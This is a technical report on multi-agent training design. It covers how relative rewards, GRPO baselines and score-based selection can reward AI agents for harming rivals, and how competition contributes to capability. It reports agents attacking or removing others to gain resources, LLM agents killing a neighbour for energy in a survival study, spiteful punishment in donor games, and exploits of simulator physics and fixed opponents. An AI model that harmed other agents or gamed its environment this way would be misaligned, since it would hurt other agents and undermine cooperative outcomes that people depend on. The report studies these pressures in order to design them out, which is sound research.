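# Designing multi-agent training to select for absolute rather than relative objectives

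## Absolute and relative objectives in multi-agent training

In multi-agent training, several AI agents learn in the same environment, so what one agent does changes what the others can achieve. Whoever runs the training can give an agent an absolute objective, where its reward depends on how well it does regardless of the others' scores, or a relative objective, where its reward depends on how much better it does than the others, measured by a margin, a win or a rank.

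The choice between absolute and relative objectives matters because an agent trained on relative rewards might come to value outranking others in itself, and give up some of its own score to place higher even where nobody rewards rank. This report calls that disposition rank-seeking. Spite is the closely related habit of accepting a loss to lower another's score. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists "undesirable dispositions from competition" among the ways selection pressures can produce bad behaviour. Whether competitive training actually produces such dispositions is an empirical question, and the report covers tests of it later. The terms need defining first, because people use "competitive" to mean several different things.

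### How several agents learn together

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) extends this to many agents in the standard way, making the next state and each agent's reward depend on all the agents' actions. Learning gets harder because each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn.

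Two training arrangements are common. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) defines self-play as training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. In population-based training, many agents (or "workers") learn at the same time, each with its own settings, such as a learning rate. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes a cycle in which each worker compares its score with those of its peers at regular intervals. A worker that has fallen behind replaces its network weights and settings with those of a better one, then randomly alters the copied settings before it resumes learning.

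Neither arrangement fixes what the agents' rewards have to do with one another. Du and colleagues distinguish three payoff structures:

- In a zero-sum game the rewards add up to zero, so one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Chess is the usual example.
- With a shared reward all agents receive the same number, which depends on their combined result. Their interests agree completely, though it becomes hard to tell whose action earned the reward.
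- In a mixed-motive environment each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive setting in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all of them lose if all do so.

### One formula for both objectives

Write $s_i$ for agent *i*'s own score and $\bar{s}_{-i}$ for the average score of the others. A single number *a* then takes the objective from one kind to the other:

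$$U_i = s_i - a\,\bar{s}_{-i}$$

When *a* = 0, the others' scores have no effect and the objective is absolute. When *a* = 1, the agent maximises its lead over the average of the others, and the objective is fully relative. When *a* is negative, the agent gains when the others do well, and the objective is usually called prosocial.

Suppose an agent's objective is its own score minus *a* times its rival's score, and it can choose between two options. Option A gives both the agent and its rival 10. Option B gives the agent 8 and the rival 2. Option A is then worth 10 − 10*a* and option B is worth 8 − 2*a*, so the agent prefers B when *a* exceeds 0.25. An agent with an absolute objective (*a* = 0) takes A and scores 10. An agent with *a* = 1 takes B and scores 8, giving up 2 points to lead its rival by 6 instead of tying.

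The threshold is 0.25 because B lowers the agent's score by 2 and the rival's by 8. The agent can therefore favor B even if it cares less than half as much about the rival's score as about its own. When an agent can do a lot of damage to a rival at little loss to itself, a very small *a* is enough to make the harm worthwhile.

The formula is established, up to a sign. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) give each agent its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others, so λ = −*a*. They point out that if every agent has λ = −1 (that is, *a* = 1), the payoffs sum to zero whatever the underlying game was. Rewarding each agent for its lead therefore turns even a perfectly cooperative task into a zero-sum game. They also point out that if every agent in a group of *n* has λ = *n* − 1, each one maximises the group total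 and the game is fully cooperative.

Rewarding wins or rank is a stepped version of the relative case, in which the reward depends only on whether an agent finishes ahead of its rivals, not on the margin. In the example, option A is a draw and option B is a win, so the agent chooses B, and it would be indifferent between B and a score of 1 against 0. Because of the steps, an agent rewarded per win has no reason to hurt a rival it has already beaten, but a strong reason to hurt one that is level with it.

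Some payoffs that compare agents are intended to do the opposite. Inequity aversion, described in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), penalises an agent both for being behind the others and for being ahead of them. This promotes fairness in the agent that is ahead, but the agent that is behind benefits when the other's score falls. With two agents and a penalty weight *w* on the gap, the trailing agent's payoff is proportional to its own score minus *w*/(1 + *w*) times the other's. A weight of 1 therefore gives it *a* = 0.5, well past the point where option B becomes the better choice. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) raises the same concern about similar methods in asymmetric games, where agents with lower rewards may act against the others to close the gap.

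### Pong with a variable reward

The cleanest early demonstration that *a* can be adjusted gradually is *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015). The experimenters trained two agents to play the video game Pong against each other. Each agent was a separate neural network that saw the raw screen and learned on its own. An agent always lost 1 point for missing the ball. The experimenters varied only the reward for the agent that had put the ball past the other, from +1 (ordinary competitive Pong) to −1 (both agents lose a point whenever the ball goes out).

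This reward for the scorer is exactly *a* if an agent's own score is defined as minus the number of balls it misses. A rival's miss doesn't change the agent's own score but lowers the rival's by 1, which adds *a* to U.

| Scorer's reward | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
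| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

At +1 the agents served quickly and played angled shots off the walls. At −1 they sometimes settled at the upper edge of the field and passed the ball back and forth horizontally, almost indefinitely. The spread in that row is very large because they found this arrangement in only some exchanges.

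In the middle row, where *a* = 0, the rallies were the shortest of all and the agents had stopped serving. Restarts took about 400 frames, which is how long they take when they happen only through random button presses. This makes sense, since an agent that can lose points but never gain any has no reason to put the ball back into play. Agents trained on an absolute objective that consists only of losses therefore learn avoidance. They may also become less skilled, because an agent that doesn't serve gets less practice, though Tampuu and colleagues did not test this explanation. An absolute reward that replaces a relative one needs to include something the agents can gain.

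The experiment is small, covering one game and two learners, with ten test games for each row of results. It shows how agents behave under the reward they were trained on, but it did not test how the competitive pair would behave in another game.

### Three places where comparison enters

In Pong, the comparison between agents was part of the payoff. Two other parts of the training process can also introduce such a comparison, and a designer who inspects only the reward function will miss both.

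In some training setups, the reward itself depends on how others did. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), for example, trains a language model to write long answers and rewards each answer for how it fares in tournaments against other answers to the same query. The training reward then stops measuring progress, because the opposition improves along with the model. The paper relies on separate evaluations to check whether the answers have improved.

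Even when payoffs are entirely absolute, training can compare agents when selecting which to keep. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) tried both comparing agents in pairs and replacing those at the bottom of the population. Under either method, an agent that scores 80 survives among agents that score 70 but is replaced among agents that score 90. When agents can influence one another's scores, copying the higher-ranked ones can reward agents for harming others.

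Many learning algorithms subtract a reference value, called a baseline, from the reward before updating the policy, to make learning more stable. If everything an agent tries earns between 90 and 100, the useful information is whether an attempt did better or worse than usual, and the subtraction isolates it. When the baseline is the average score of other agents or other attempts, the update depends on how an attempt compares with those others, even though the reward does not.

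The baseline causes the most confusion, mainly because of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a very common method for training language models. For each prompt, the model produces a group of *K* responses, and GRPO gives each one an "advantage". Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Leaving out a normalising factor, *CoRPO* (2025) writes the advantage as the response's reward minus the group's mean reward. This equals (*K* − 1)/*K* times the response's lead over the average of the others, which is U with *a* = 1, on a different scale. With groups of two and the usual normalisation, it becomes the stepped version. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the advantage then depends only on which response scored higher.

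GRPO does not ordinarily train models to outrank their rivals. If a model writes two separate solutions to a maths problem, one right (reward 1) and one wrong (reward 0), their advantages are +½ and −½. But the wrong solution would have received a reward of 0 whatever the right one contained. For either solution, the other's reward is a fixed number, and subtracting a fixed number from every option doesn't change which option is best.

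The formal version is one line long. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives it for any baseline *b* that does not depend on the action: averaged over the actions the policy might take, the baseline contributes *b* times the gradient of the sum of all action probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The baseline changes how noisy the updates are and leaves their average direction alone. (The group mean also contains the response's own reward, which only shortens the step a little.)

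This holds even when attempts share their circumstances. In *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), all attempts at a task faced the same schedule of tool failures, but the model chose its actions independently in each. A baseline computed from the mean of the other attempts stays unbiased in this setup because no attempt causes the tool failures that another faces.

The argument fails once one attempt can change another's reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the average update then follows the response's own expected reward minus 1/(*K* − 1) times its total effect on the rewards of its *K* − 1 groupmates. Dividing that total by *K* − 1 gives the average effect per groupmate, so this is again U with *a* = 1, but the second term is no longer constant. Training therefore favours a response for lowering its groupmates' rewards as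 well as for raising its own.

Gao and colleagues study rewards for variety. If two responses each earn a bonus for differing from the other, GRPO cancels the bonus when it subtracts the group's average reward, so the bonus has no effect on the update. They tested this on survey questions, where a 9-billion-parameter model had to reproduce the spread of answers that people in a given country had given. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model converge on the majority answer and raised its squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method, which adds each response's effect on its groupmates' rewards, reduced the error to 0.08. Using groups of four or eight reduced GRPO's error only to about 0.18.

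In these experiments, the responses affected each other only through the reward formula. But the derivation depends on one attempt changing another's expected reward, by whatever route, so the result should also apply when a developer puts *K* agents into one shared world and subtracts that episode's average score from each agent's score. This is an inference that Gao and colleagues did not test. They do note that multi-agent variants of GRPO are unaffected if they take the baseline from independent episodes, which is an easy precaution.

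A separate objection to using GRPO with several agents is easily confused with this one. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) avoids GRPO for a chain of cooperating agents because the later agents receive different inputs in each attempt, which makes comparing their attempts a poor way to measure performance. This problem doesn't give any agent a reason to do harm.

### Where the distinction stops helping

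In a zero-sum game, absolute and relative objectives coincide. With two players, the rival's score is always minus the agent's own, so U becomes (1 + *a*) times the agent's own score. For any *a* above −1 this multiplier is positive, and multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change an agent's choices. With *n* players the multiplier is 1 + *a*/(*n* − 1), and the same holds. A developer who switches chess agents from a relative reward to one based only on their own score therefore doesn't change what they are trained to do. Tampuu and colleagues got different behaviour in Pong because they changed the payoffs, which made the game no longer zero-sum.

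The other difficulty is that an agent with a perfectly absolute objective may still harm others when resources are scarce. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Agents are rewarded only for the apples they collect, not for hitting a rival, so *a* = 0 by construction. After 40 million training steps, the agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or removals were long, and less when apples were plentiful or removals were short. Removing a rival leaves more apples for the agent that remains. The group as a whole does worse, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) notes, because fighting takes time away from collecting.

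Similar behaviour has appeared in language models that had no training in the game. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put pairs of agents into a simulated world where they had almost no energy left and could find no more, but could kill their neighbour and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models never did. Calling the situation a game in the prompt cut GPT-4o's rate to 16.7%. These are older models, and the percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials per model, which is too few to rank them. An attack in this setting also doesn't prove that the agent had a relative objective, because it stood to gain energy and may have attacked only for that reason.

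An agent does this kind of harm to raise its own score, so it has no reason to do it when apples are plentiful. An agent with *a* above 0.25 would still choose 8 for itself and 2 for the other over 10 each. Under scarcity, however, the two agents may act exactly alike, so observing them only in that setting cannot distinguish them. Villin and Dimitrakakis met a general form of this problem when they tried to infer motives from behaviour. Even when the altruism levels were known, observing one fixed group left the agents' own rewards ambiguous. They could reliably recover both rewards and altruism levels only by observing the same agents in several different groups.

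## How selection by score comes to reward harming rivals

The agents in Gathering gained apples by removing a rival. When training copies the best scorers in a pool and discards the rest, it can also favour an agent that lowers its own score by harming others, provided the others lose more on average.

Schaffer (1988) gave the effect its standard form in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population follows it, no newcomer with a different strategy can do better than the rest and spread. The original definition assumed an infinite population, where one newcomer cannot noticeably change the average payoff. Schaffer extended it to finite populations and found that a player following a stable strategy acts to increase its own payoff and to decrease its competitors' payoffs,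 and that the tendency to harm competitors is stronger in smaller populations.

Even without rivalry, selection can favour behaviour that is not best for the individual. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which models AI agents under a process that copies successful behaviour, points out that the best choice for one instance may not be best for a population of copies facing the same uncertainty. Schaffer's effect differs because it depends on the harm an agent does to others.

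### The size of the push

Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, follows Schaffer's approach for a pool of *N* agents who play in matches of *n*. Everyone uses the same strategy except one newcomer. Write $s_{\text{new}}$ for the newcomer's score, $s_{\text{co}}$ for the average score of the agents in its match, and $s_{\text{out}}$ for the score of agents in matches without it. If the trainer draws matches at random, any given incumbent has a chance of (*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) of sharing the newcomer's match. The newcomer's advantage over the average incumbent is therefore

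$$A = s_{\text{new}} - \frac{n-1}{N-1}\,s_{\text{co}} - \frac{N-n}{N-1}\,s_{\text{out}}$$

and the newcomer spreads if *A* is positive. Nothing it does can change the last term. What remains is U from the previous section, with *a* = (*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) and the average taken over the newcomer's co-players.

In two-player matches the weight is 1/(*N* − 1), which is 1 in a pool of two and about 0.01 in a pool of a hundred. If the whole pool plays in one match (*n* = *N*), the weight is 1 and selection is fully relative, however large the pool. With 5 players drawn from a pool of 50, the weight is 4/49, or about 0.08.

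Because $s_{\text{co}}$ is an average over *n* − 1 agents, the *n* − 1 cancels, and selection rewards harm when the total damage to co-players exceeds *N* − 1 times the newcomer's own loss. In the pool of 50, a newcomer that gives up 1 point must destroy more than 49 points in total among its four co-players to benefit. The size of the match only limits how many agents the newcomer can harm.

The small weight on the opponent's payoff depends on random matching and on comparison with the population mean. If the trainer instead compares each agent only with the opponent it has just played, the size of the pool stops mattering. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) recounts that Morgan and Steiglitz modelled this case in 2003. In their model, a strategy grows according to its own payoff minus its opponent's payoff in the same match, so *a* = 1 even in an infinite population.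 A tournament in which the winner of each match replaces the loser has this property. Comparing agents in pairs doesn't cause the problem by itself, because if the trainer picks the other agent at random from the whole pool, that agent's expected score is the pool's mean and the weight is small again.

Selection that keeps a top fraction compares each agent with a cutoff rather than the mean, and the two comparisons can give different results. Suppose 50 agents would each score 10, but one of them, a newcomer, gives up 0.3 points to cut its four co-players to 6. The other 49 agents now average 9.67, so the newcomer's 9.7 beats the mean, but 45 untouched agents still rank above it. Discarding the bottom half would remove the newcomer, while discarding only the bottom four would keep it, because its victims fill all four places. The weight is therefore a rough guide for ranked selection, and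 agents near the cutoff may have a much stronger incentive to harm rivals than it suggests.

### Two firms that ruin each other

Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both maximise their own profit, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

Now one firm raises its output to 5. The price drops to 3, so that firm earns 15 and its rival earns 12. The firm has lost 1 and its rival has lost 4, so it outscores its rival despite earning less than before. If the rival also raises its output to 5, each earns 10. If one firm then raises its output to 6, it earns 6 and its rival earns 5, so it again outscores its rival.

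If a firm produces *x*, its rival produces *y*, and both sell at a price of 12 − *x* − *y*, the firm's lead in profit is (12 − *x* − *y*)(*x* − *y*). The slope of the lead in *x* is 12 − 2*x*, so the lead is largest at *x* = 6 whatever the rival produces. With both firms at 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything. If one firm then cuts back to 5, the price rises to 1, and that firm earns 5 while its rival earns 6. Both are better off, but selection on relative profit rejects the change because the firm that made it now trails its rival.

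Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, showed in general that when identical firms imitate the most profitable one, they end at the Walrasian outcome, where the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. This contradicts Milton Friedman's conjecture that surviving firms behave as if they maximised profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, had shown that the conjecture can fail whenever firms are large enough to affect the price.

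A pool of two firms is the extreme case. If firms copy each other across many two-firm markets, Ireland's formula gives a stable output of 12/(3 − 1/(*N* − 1)) per firm, where *N* is the total number of firms in the pool.

| Firms in the pool | Weight on the rival's profit | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.15 | 15.3 |
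| 50 | 0.02 | 4.03 | 15.9 |
| Very many | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Most of the damage is gone once there are ten firms. Some spite persists with any finite number of firms because a small amount of it barely lowers a firm's own profit. Profit peaks at an output of 4, so a firm that raises its output to 4.1 reduces its profit by only 0.01 but its rival's by 0.4.

The same thing happens in contests, where players put in effort to win a single prize. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, compare the effort that selection favours with the effort of players who care only about their own payoff. When the whole population of *n* may enter the contest, selection multiplies effort by *n*/(*n* − 1). For example, if two players always enter and their chances of winning equal their shares of the total effort, each puts in effort worth a quarter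 of the prize under an absolute objective and half under selection. Their combined effort under selection is therefore worth as much as the prize. With ten players, the excess is 11%. Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extends Vega-Redondo's result to a broader class that includes games over a common resource, roughly the kind of game Gathering is.

Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) show in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that the theorem's conclusion no longer holds if firms' costs differ even slightly. Imitators then spend some part of the long run at every outcome in which all firms choose the same output. Apesteguia and colleagues tested whether this mattered in a market experiment with human subjects, and the Walrasian outcome still predicted behaviour well.

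The outcome also depends on whom the firms copy. Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, ran two variants of a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a set of rules, copies the better ones and alters them at random. When firms drew on one common set of rules, the market converged to the Walrasian outcome. When each firm kept its own set and compared only those rules, the market reached the outcome of own-profit maximisers (4 each, in the example above). Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007), in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, note that Arifovic and Maschek have challenged these simulations over Vriend's particular algorithm and cost structure. Their own analysis supports the contrast, though individual learning reaches the own-profit outcome only under certain conditions. They also show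 that the Walrasian outcome is stable even when several firms cut output together.

### When a spiteful disposition pays for itself

Spite that depends on comparison fades as the pool grows, but a different kind can persist in very large pools. Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, models selection on preferences rather than on actions. Agents have some degree of altruism or spite, choose the actions that suit those preferences, and reproduce according to their material payoff alone.

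In the two-firm market, a relative objective can raise a firm's absolute score. A spiteful firm, which cares only about its lead over its rival, always produces 6. If the rival knows this and maximises its own profit, it produces 3. The price is then 3, and the spiteful firm earns 18 to its rival's 9, which is 2 more than it would have earned as an ordinary profit-maximiser. Two spiteful firms would both earn zero, so selection stops short of full spite. For a very large pool, the example gives a stable weight of *a* = 1/3, at which both firms produce 4.5 and earn 13.5.

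Whether selection favours altruism or spite depends on how one agent's action affects the other's payoff. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* summarises two earlier results. Bester and Güth found that altruistic preferences are stable when a higher action by one agent raises the other's payoff, and Bolle and Possajennikov extended the model to explain spite when a higher action lowers it.

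The other condition is that rivals can recognise spite. In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov finds that spiteful preferences are stable for a large set of parameters, but that only selfish preferences are stable when agents have incomplete information. A rival that cannot recognise a spiteful firm has no reason to back down, so the firm just loses profit by being spiteful. Agents that train against the same partners for a long time may learn one another's habits well enough to recognise spite. Changing partners often and hiding their identities should then weaken the effect, although this extrapolates from models of firms to trained agents.

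### What a trainer can change

Because the pressure to harm rivals comes from the selection step, a trainer can reduce it there without changing the reward. One way is to select whole groups, which a later section covers. The other changes below are based on the derivation rather than on trials with trained agents.

The easiest way to reduce the reward for harming rivals is to enlarge the pool and keep matches small. Pool size, *N*, is the number of agents competing for the same places, so a trainer who divides 50 agents into ten pools of 5 and selects within each has *N* = 5. If each pool also plays as a single match, selection is fully relative even though there are 50 agents in total. However, a fixed compute budget gives each agent less training as the pool grows, and small matches rule out tasks that need many participants.

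A large pool also doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Effects of group size and population size on the evolutionary stability of cooperation* analyses a snowdrift game, in which everyone benefits from the shared work but each player bears the burden of its own contribution. In many cases where cooperation is stable in an infinite population, it is unstable in any finite one, "no matter how large", and players end up contributing nothing.

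Scoring candidates in separate copies of the environment is more thorough. Each candidate plays with partners from a fixed panel and never meets the agents it competes with for survival, so harming a co-player lowers a score that has zero weight in selection. This is the same precaution as taking GRPO's baseline from independent episodes. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) includes a suitable panel, fixed at the start and never subject to selection, but uses it only to measure whether its language-model agents have improved. Their fitness still comes from matches against current rivals.

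Scoring candidates against a fixed panel takes a lot of computation. A match among five candidates produces five usable scores, while a match between one candidate and four panel members produces one, so a trainer needs five times as many matches for the same number of scores. Because the panel doesn't change, candidates may also outgrow it or learn to exploit its weaknesses. Even with zero weight on rivals' scores, selection neither favours nor penalises harm that leaves an agent's own score unchanged, and it still favours harm that raises that score, as in Gathering.

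The remaining option is to keep every agent that scores above a fixed threshold, instead of keeping the top fraction. This works only if the threshold replaces the comparison between agents. Ireland gives an example in which a survival floor is added to the comparison instead, with four agents in two matches. The newcomer scores −1, its co-player −10, and the two agents in the other match 2 each. The other three agents average −2, so the newcomer wins the comparison, but a floor of zero stops it from spreading. If the newcomer scores 1 and the other scores stay the same, it clears the floor and spreads, even though the agents in the other match score twice as much.

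Limited compute makes it hard to replace the comparison entirely. Suppose a trainer has room for ten agents. If all ten pass the threshold, each keeps one place. If only five pass and the trainer fills the gaps with copies of the survivors, each survivor gets two places. An agent that pushes five rivals below the threshold therefore doubles its share of the pool, so selection again rewards harming rivals.

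The opposite problem arises when more agents pass than there is room for, so the trainer has to drop some. Ranking them is the obvious way to choose. *Inheritance as an Admission Test* uses a fixed pool, where each generation adds *k* new agents and removes *k*, with odds of removal that depend on rank. Drawing lots among the agents that pass would remove the advantage of ranking higher, but eliminating a rival would still improve an agent's odds in the draw.

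Keeping spare room in the pool avoids both problems. The trainer sets the threshold high enough that the survivors seldom fill the pool, and gives the empty places to new agents or to copies of a model saved earlier. This slows progress, since the best agents no longer multiply. The threshold also has to rise as agents improve, and the trainer has to set it from something outside the pool. A threshold equal to the previous generation's median score would again compare agents with each other, one generation late.

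### Selection among language-model agents

The theory covers which variants spread but not which ones appear. An experiment on language models from 2024 suggests that, for such models, which variants appear may matter more.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve agents running on the same model play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the researchers paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose how much to give up, and the other received double that amount. No two agents met twice. Donors could see what the recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before, and so on, up to three steps back. After the last round, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. The researchers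 told the agents in the prompt that only the best-performing half would survive. The experiment ran for ten generations, with five runs per model.

A gift in this game lowers the donor's resources and raises a rival's, so it hurts the donor twice when the two are compared, unless others repay generosity. As this would suggest, average resources fell in all five GPT-4o runs. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, they rose in several runs and then collapsed. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they rose when averaged across runs, but in only three of the five. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54% of its resources in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome.

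When selection keeps only the richest half of agents, generous agents can survive through their reputation. If donors give more to recipients with a record of generosity, being generous makes an agent richer. In the best Claude run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Claude's gains were smaller when donors could see only one step back.

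Vallinder and Hughes also tried a version in which a donor could spend *x* units to take 2*x* from the recipient. By the rule derived above, this is a poor way to win the comparison, because the donor loses *x* while lowering the average of the eleven others by only 0.18*x*. Gemini agents nevertheless used this punishment in 14.29% of encounters, and their resources fell substantially. Claude agents used it in 0.06%, and their resources increased. Frequent punishment isn't proof of spite, since people also punish to enforce cooperation, but it did not produce cooperation among the Gemini agents.

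Selection may not have produced Claude's cooperation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. As Vallinder and Hughes note, the trends may therefore come from how each model rewrites a strategy. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this by including a neutral condition, without selection, in its own market experiment. It also withholds the market's rules from the agents so that they cannot plan around them. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses the donation game to study how public gossip supports cooperation among self-interested agents. Neither paper replicates the original experiment, and the models that Vallinder and Hughes tested are long out of date. Each of their runs also used only one model, so they did not test whether a cooperative Claude population could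 withstand a newcomer built on a less generous model.

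## What competition contributes to capability

Trainers put up with these pressures because competition has produced very capable agents. TD-Gammon, the first program to compete with human experts at backgammon, learned by playing against itself. So did AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go. But a contest gives a learner several things at once, and a designer who wants the capability without the rivalry needs to know which of them does the work:

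- The difficulty tracks the learner, because a copy of the learner improves as fast as the learner does.
- New problems keep arriving, because each new strategy on one side gives the other side something to solve.
- The result needs no human label, because the rules of the game decide who won.
- Training pushes the opponent to find the learner's weaknesses, because the opponent gains whenever the learner fails.

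### A rival that keeps changing the task

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes et al., 2019) starts with a one-player game in which the player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once a learner finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

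The example illustrates what they call the "problem problem": an agent can only become as clever as its environments require, and building environments by hand is slow. They propose using an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that agents create for one another by adapting. When one player changes strategy, the other player's best reply changes too. Once the second player learns that reply, the first player's strategy earns less reward than before, so the first player has to find another. Neither needs a separate reward for trying new things, because each explores only when its old behaviour stops working.

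An evenly matched opponent helps a learner because the learner's reward varies most when either side could win. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss 0, and the learner wins a share *p* of its games. The variance of its reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the players are even, about 0.01 when the learner wins one game in a hundred, and zero when it always loses. A learner that always loses earns its average reward in every game, so an update that subtracts the average changes nothing. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an untrained agent that plays a grandmaster, never wins, and so never gets a signal to learn from. Against a copy of itself, the same agent wins about half its games from the start.

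### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They put one to three hiders and one to three seekers into a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. After a head start during which the seekers could not move, each hider received 1 while the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

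At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to push boxes together and lock them in place as a shelter. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in. 10 million episodes later, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building anything.

The experimenters expected the contest to end at that point. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along while holding a box they stood on. The hiders responded by locking every box first. This was the sixth stage, and in each stage one team had created a new problem for the other.

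Baker and colleagues also trained agents without an opponent, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely met. Those agents moved boxes about when the reward was based only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it was based on everything the agents could observe. Someone therefore had to choose by hand what was worth exploring, which was unnecessary in hide-and-seek because the agents had an opposing team.

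Competition was not the only source of capability, though. Fewer stages appeared when the experimenters randomised the environment less, so the variety they had built in by hand also mattered. Teamwork within each side came from a shared reward, and teams of three hiders locked 36% more boxes during the head start than a single hider. Baker and colleagues also thought the game had probably run out of strategies after the sixth stage.

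The skills from hide-and-seek carried over only partly to five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. On three of them, agents that had first played hide-and-seek did slightly better than both agents starting from scratch and agents trained to explore. They did slightly worse than the explorers at counting hidden boxes, and they learned to build a shelter around an object more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though they had spent millions of episodes building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled for further training to reuse.

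### Zero-sum games as practice in reasoning

Researchers can now test transfer more directly by training a language model on games and then testing it on mathematics. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny poker game) and a simple negotiation game. Each model played both sides and received a reward of 1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. Training ran for 400 steps of 128 samples and included no mathematics problems.

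The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters and no previous training in following instructions. Its average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. An 8-billion-parameter version rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. Models that had already had more training improved much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4. Some of the large gains may therefore come from drawing out existing abilities, which other training would also have done.

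In one control, the 4-billion-parameter model imitated 25,000 games played by a larger model, which raised its average to 39.7%. Copying good play, with no reward for winning, therefore produced more than half of the gain. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone reached 43.4%, so adding the other two games contributed only about one point.

Liu and colleagues also ran a control that bears directly on difficulty, replacing the copy of the model with an opponent that did not learn. Training collapsed against a random opponent. Against the fixed model Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the learner's win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found strategies that exploited that opponent. In self-play, the learner's win rate against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%. Opposed payoffs cannot explain the difference, since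 every run had them, but an opponent that keeps up with the learner can.

Opposed payoffs also made training unstable, because the same weights received both +1 and −1 from the same game. Liu and colleagues stabilized it by subtracting a separate running average of the payoffs for each game and role. Without this step, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its benchmark scores fell.

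The experiments included no cooperative games, so they cannot show whether competition was necessary. MARSHAL, a later system, compares cooperative with competitive games, and the section on limiting zero-sum games discusses its results.

### More games from a generator

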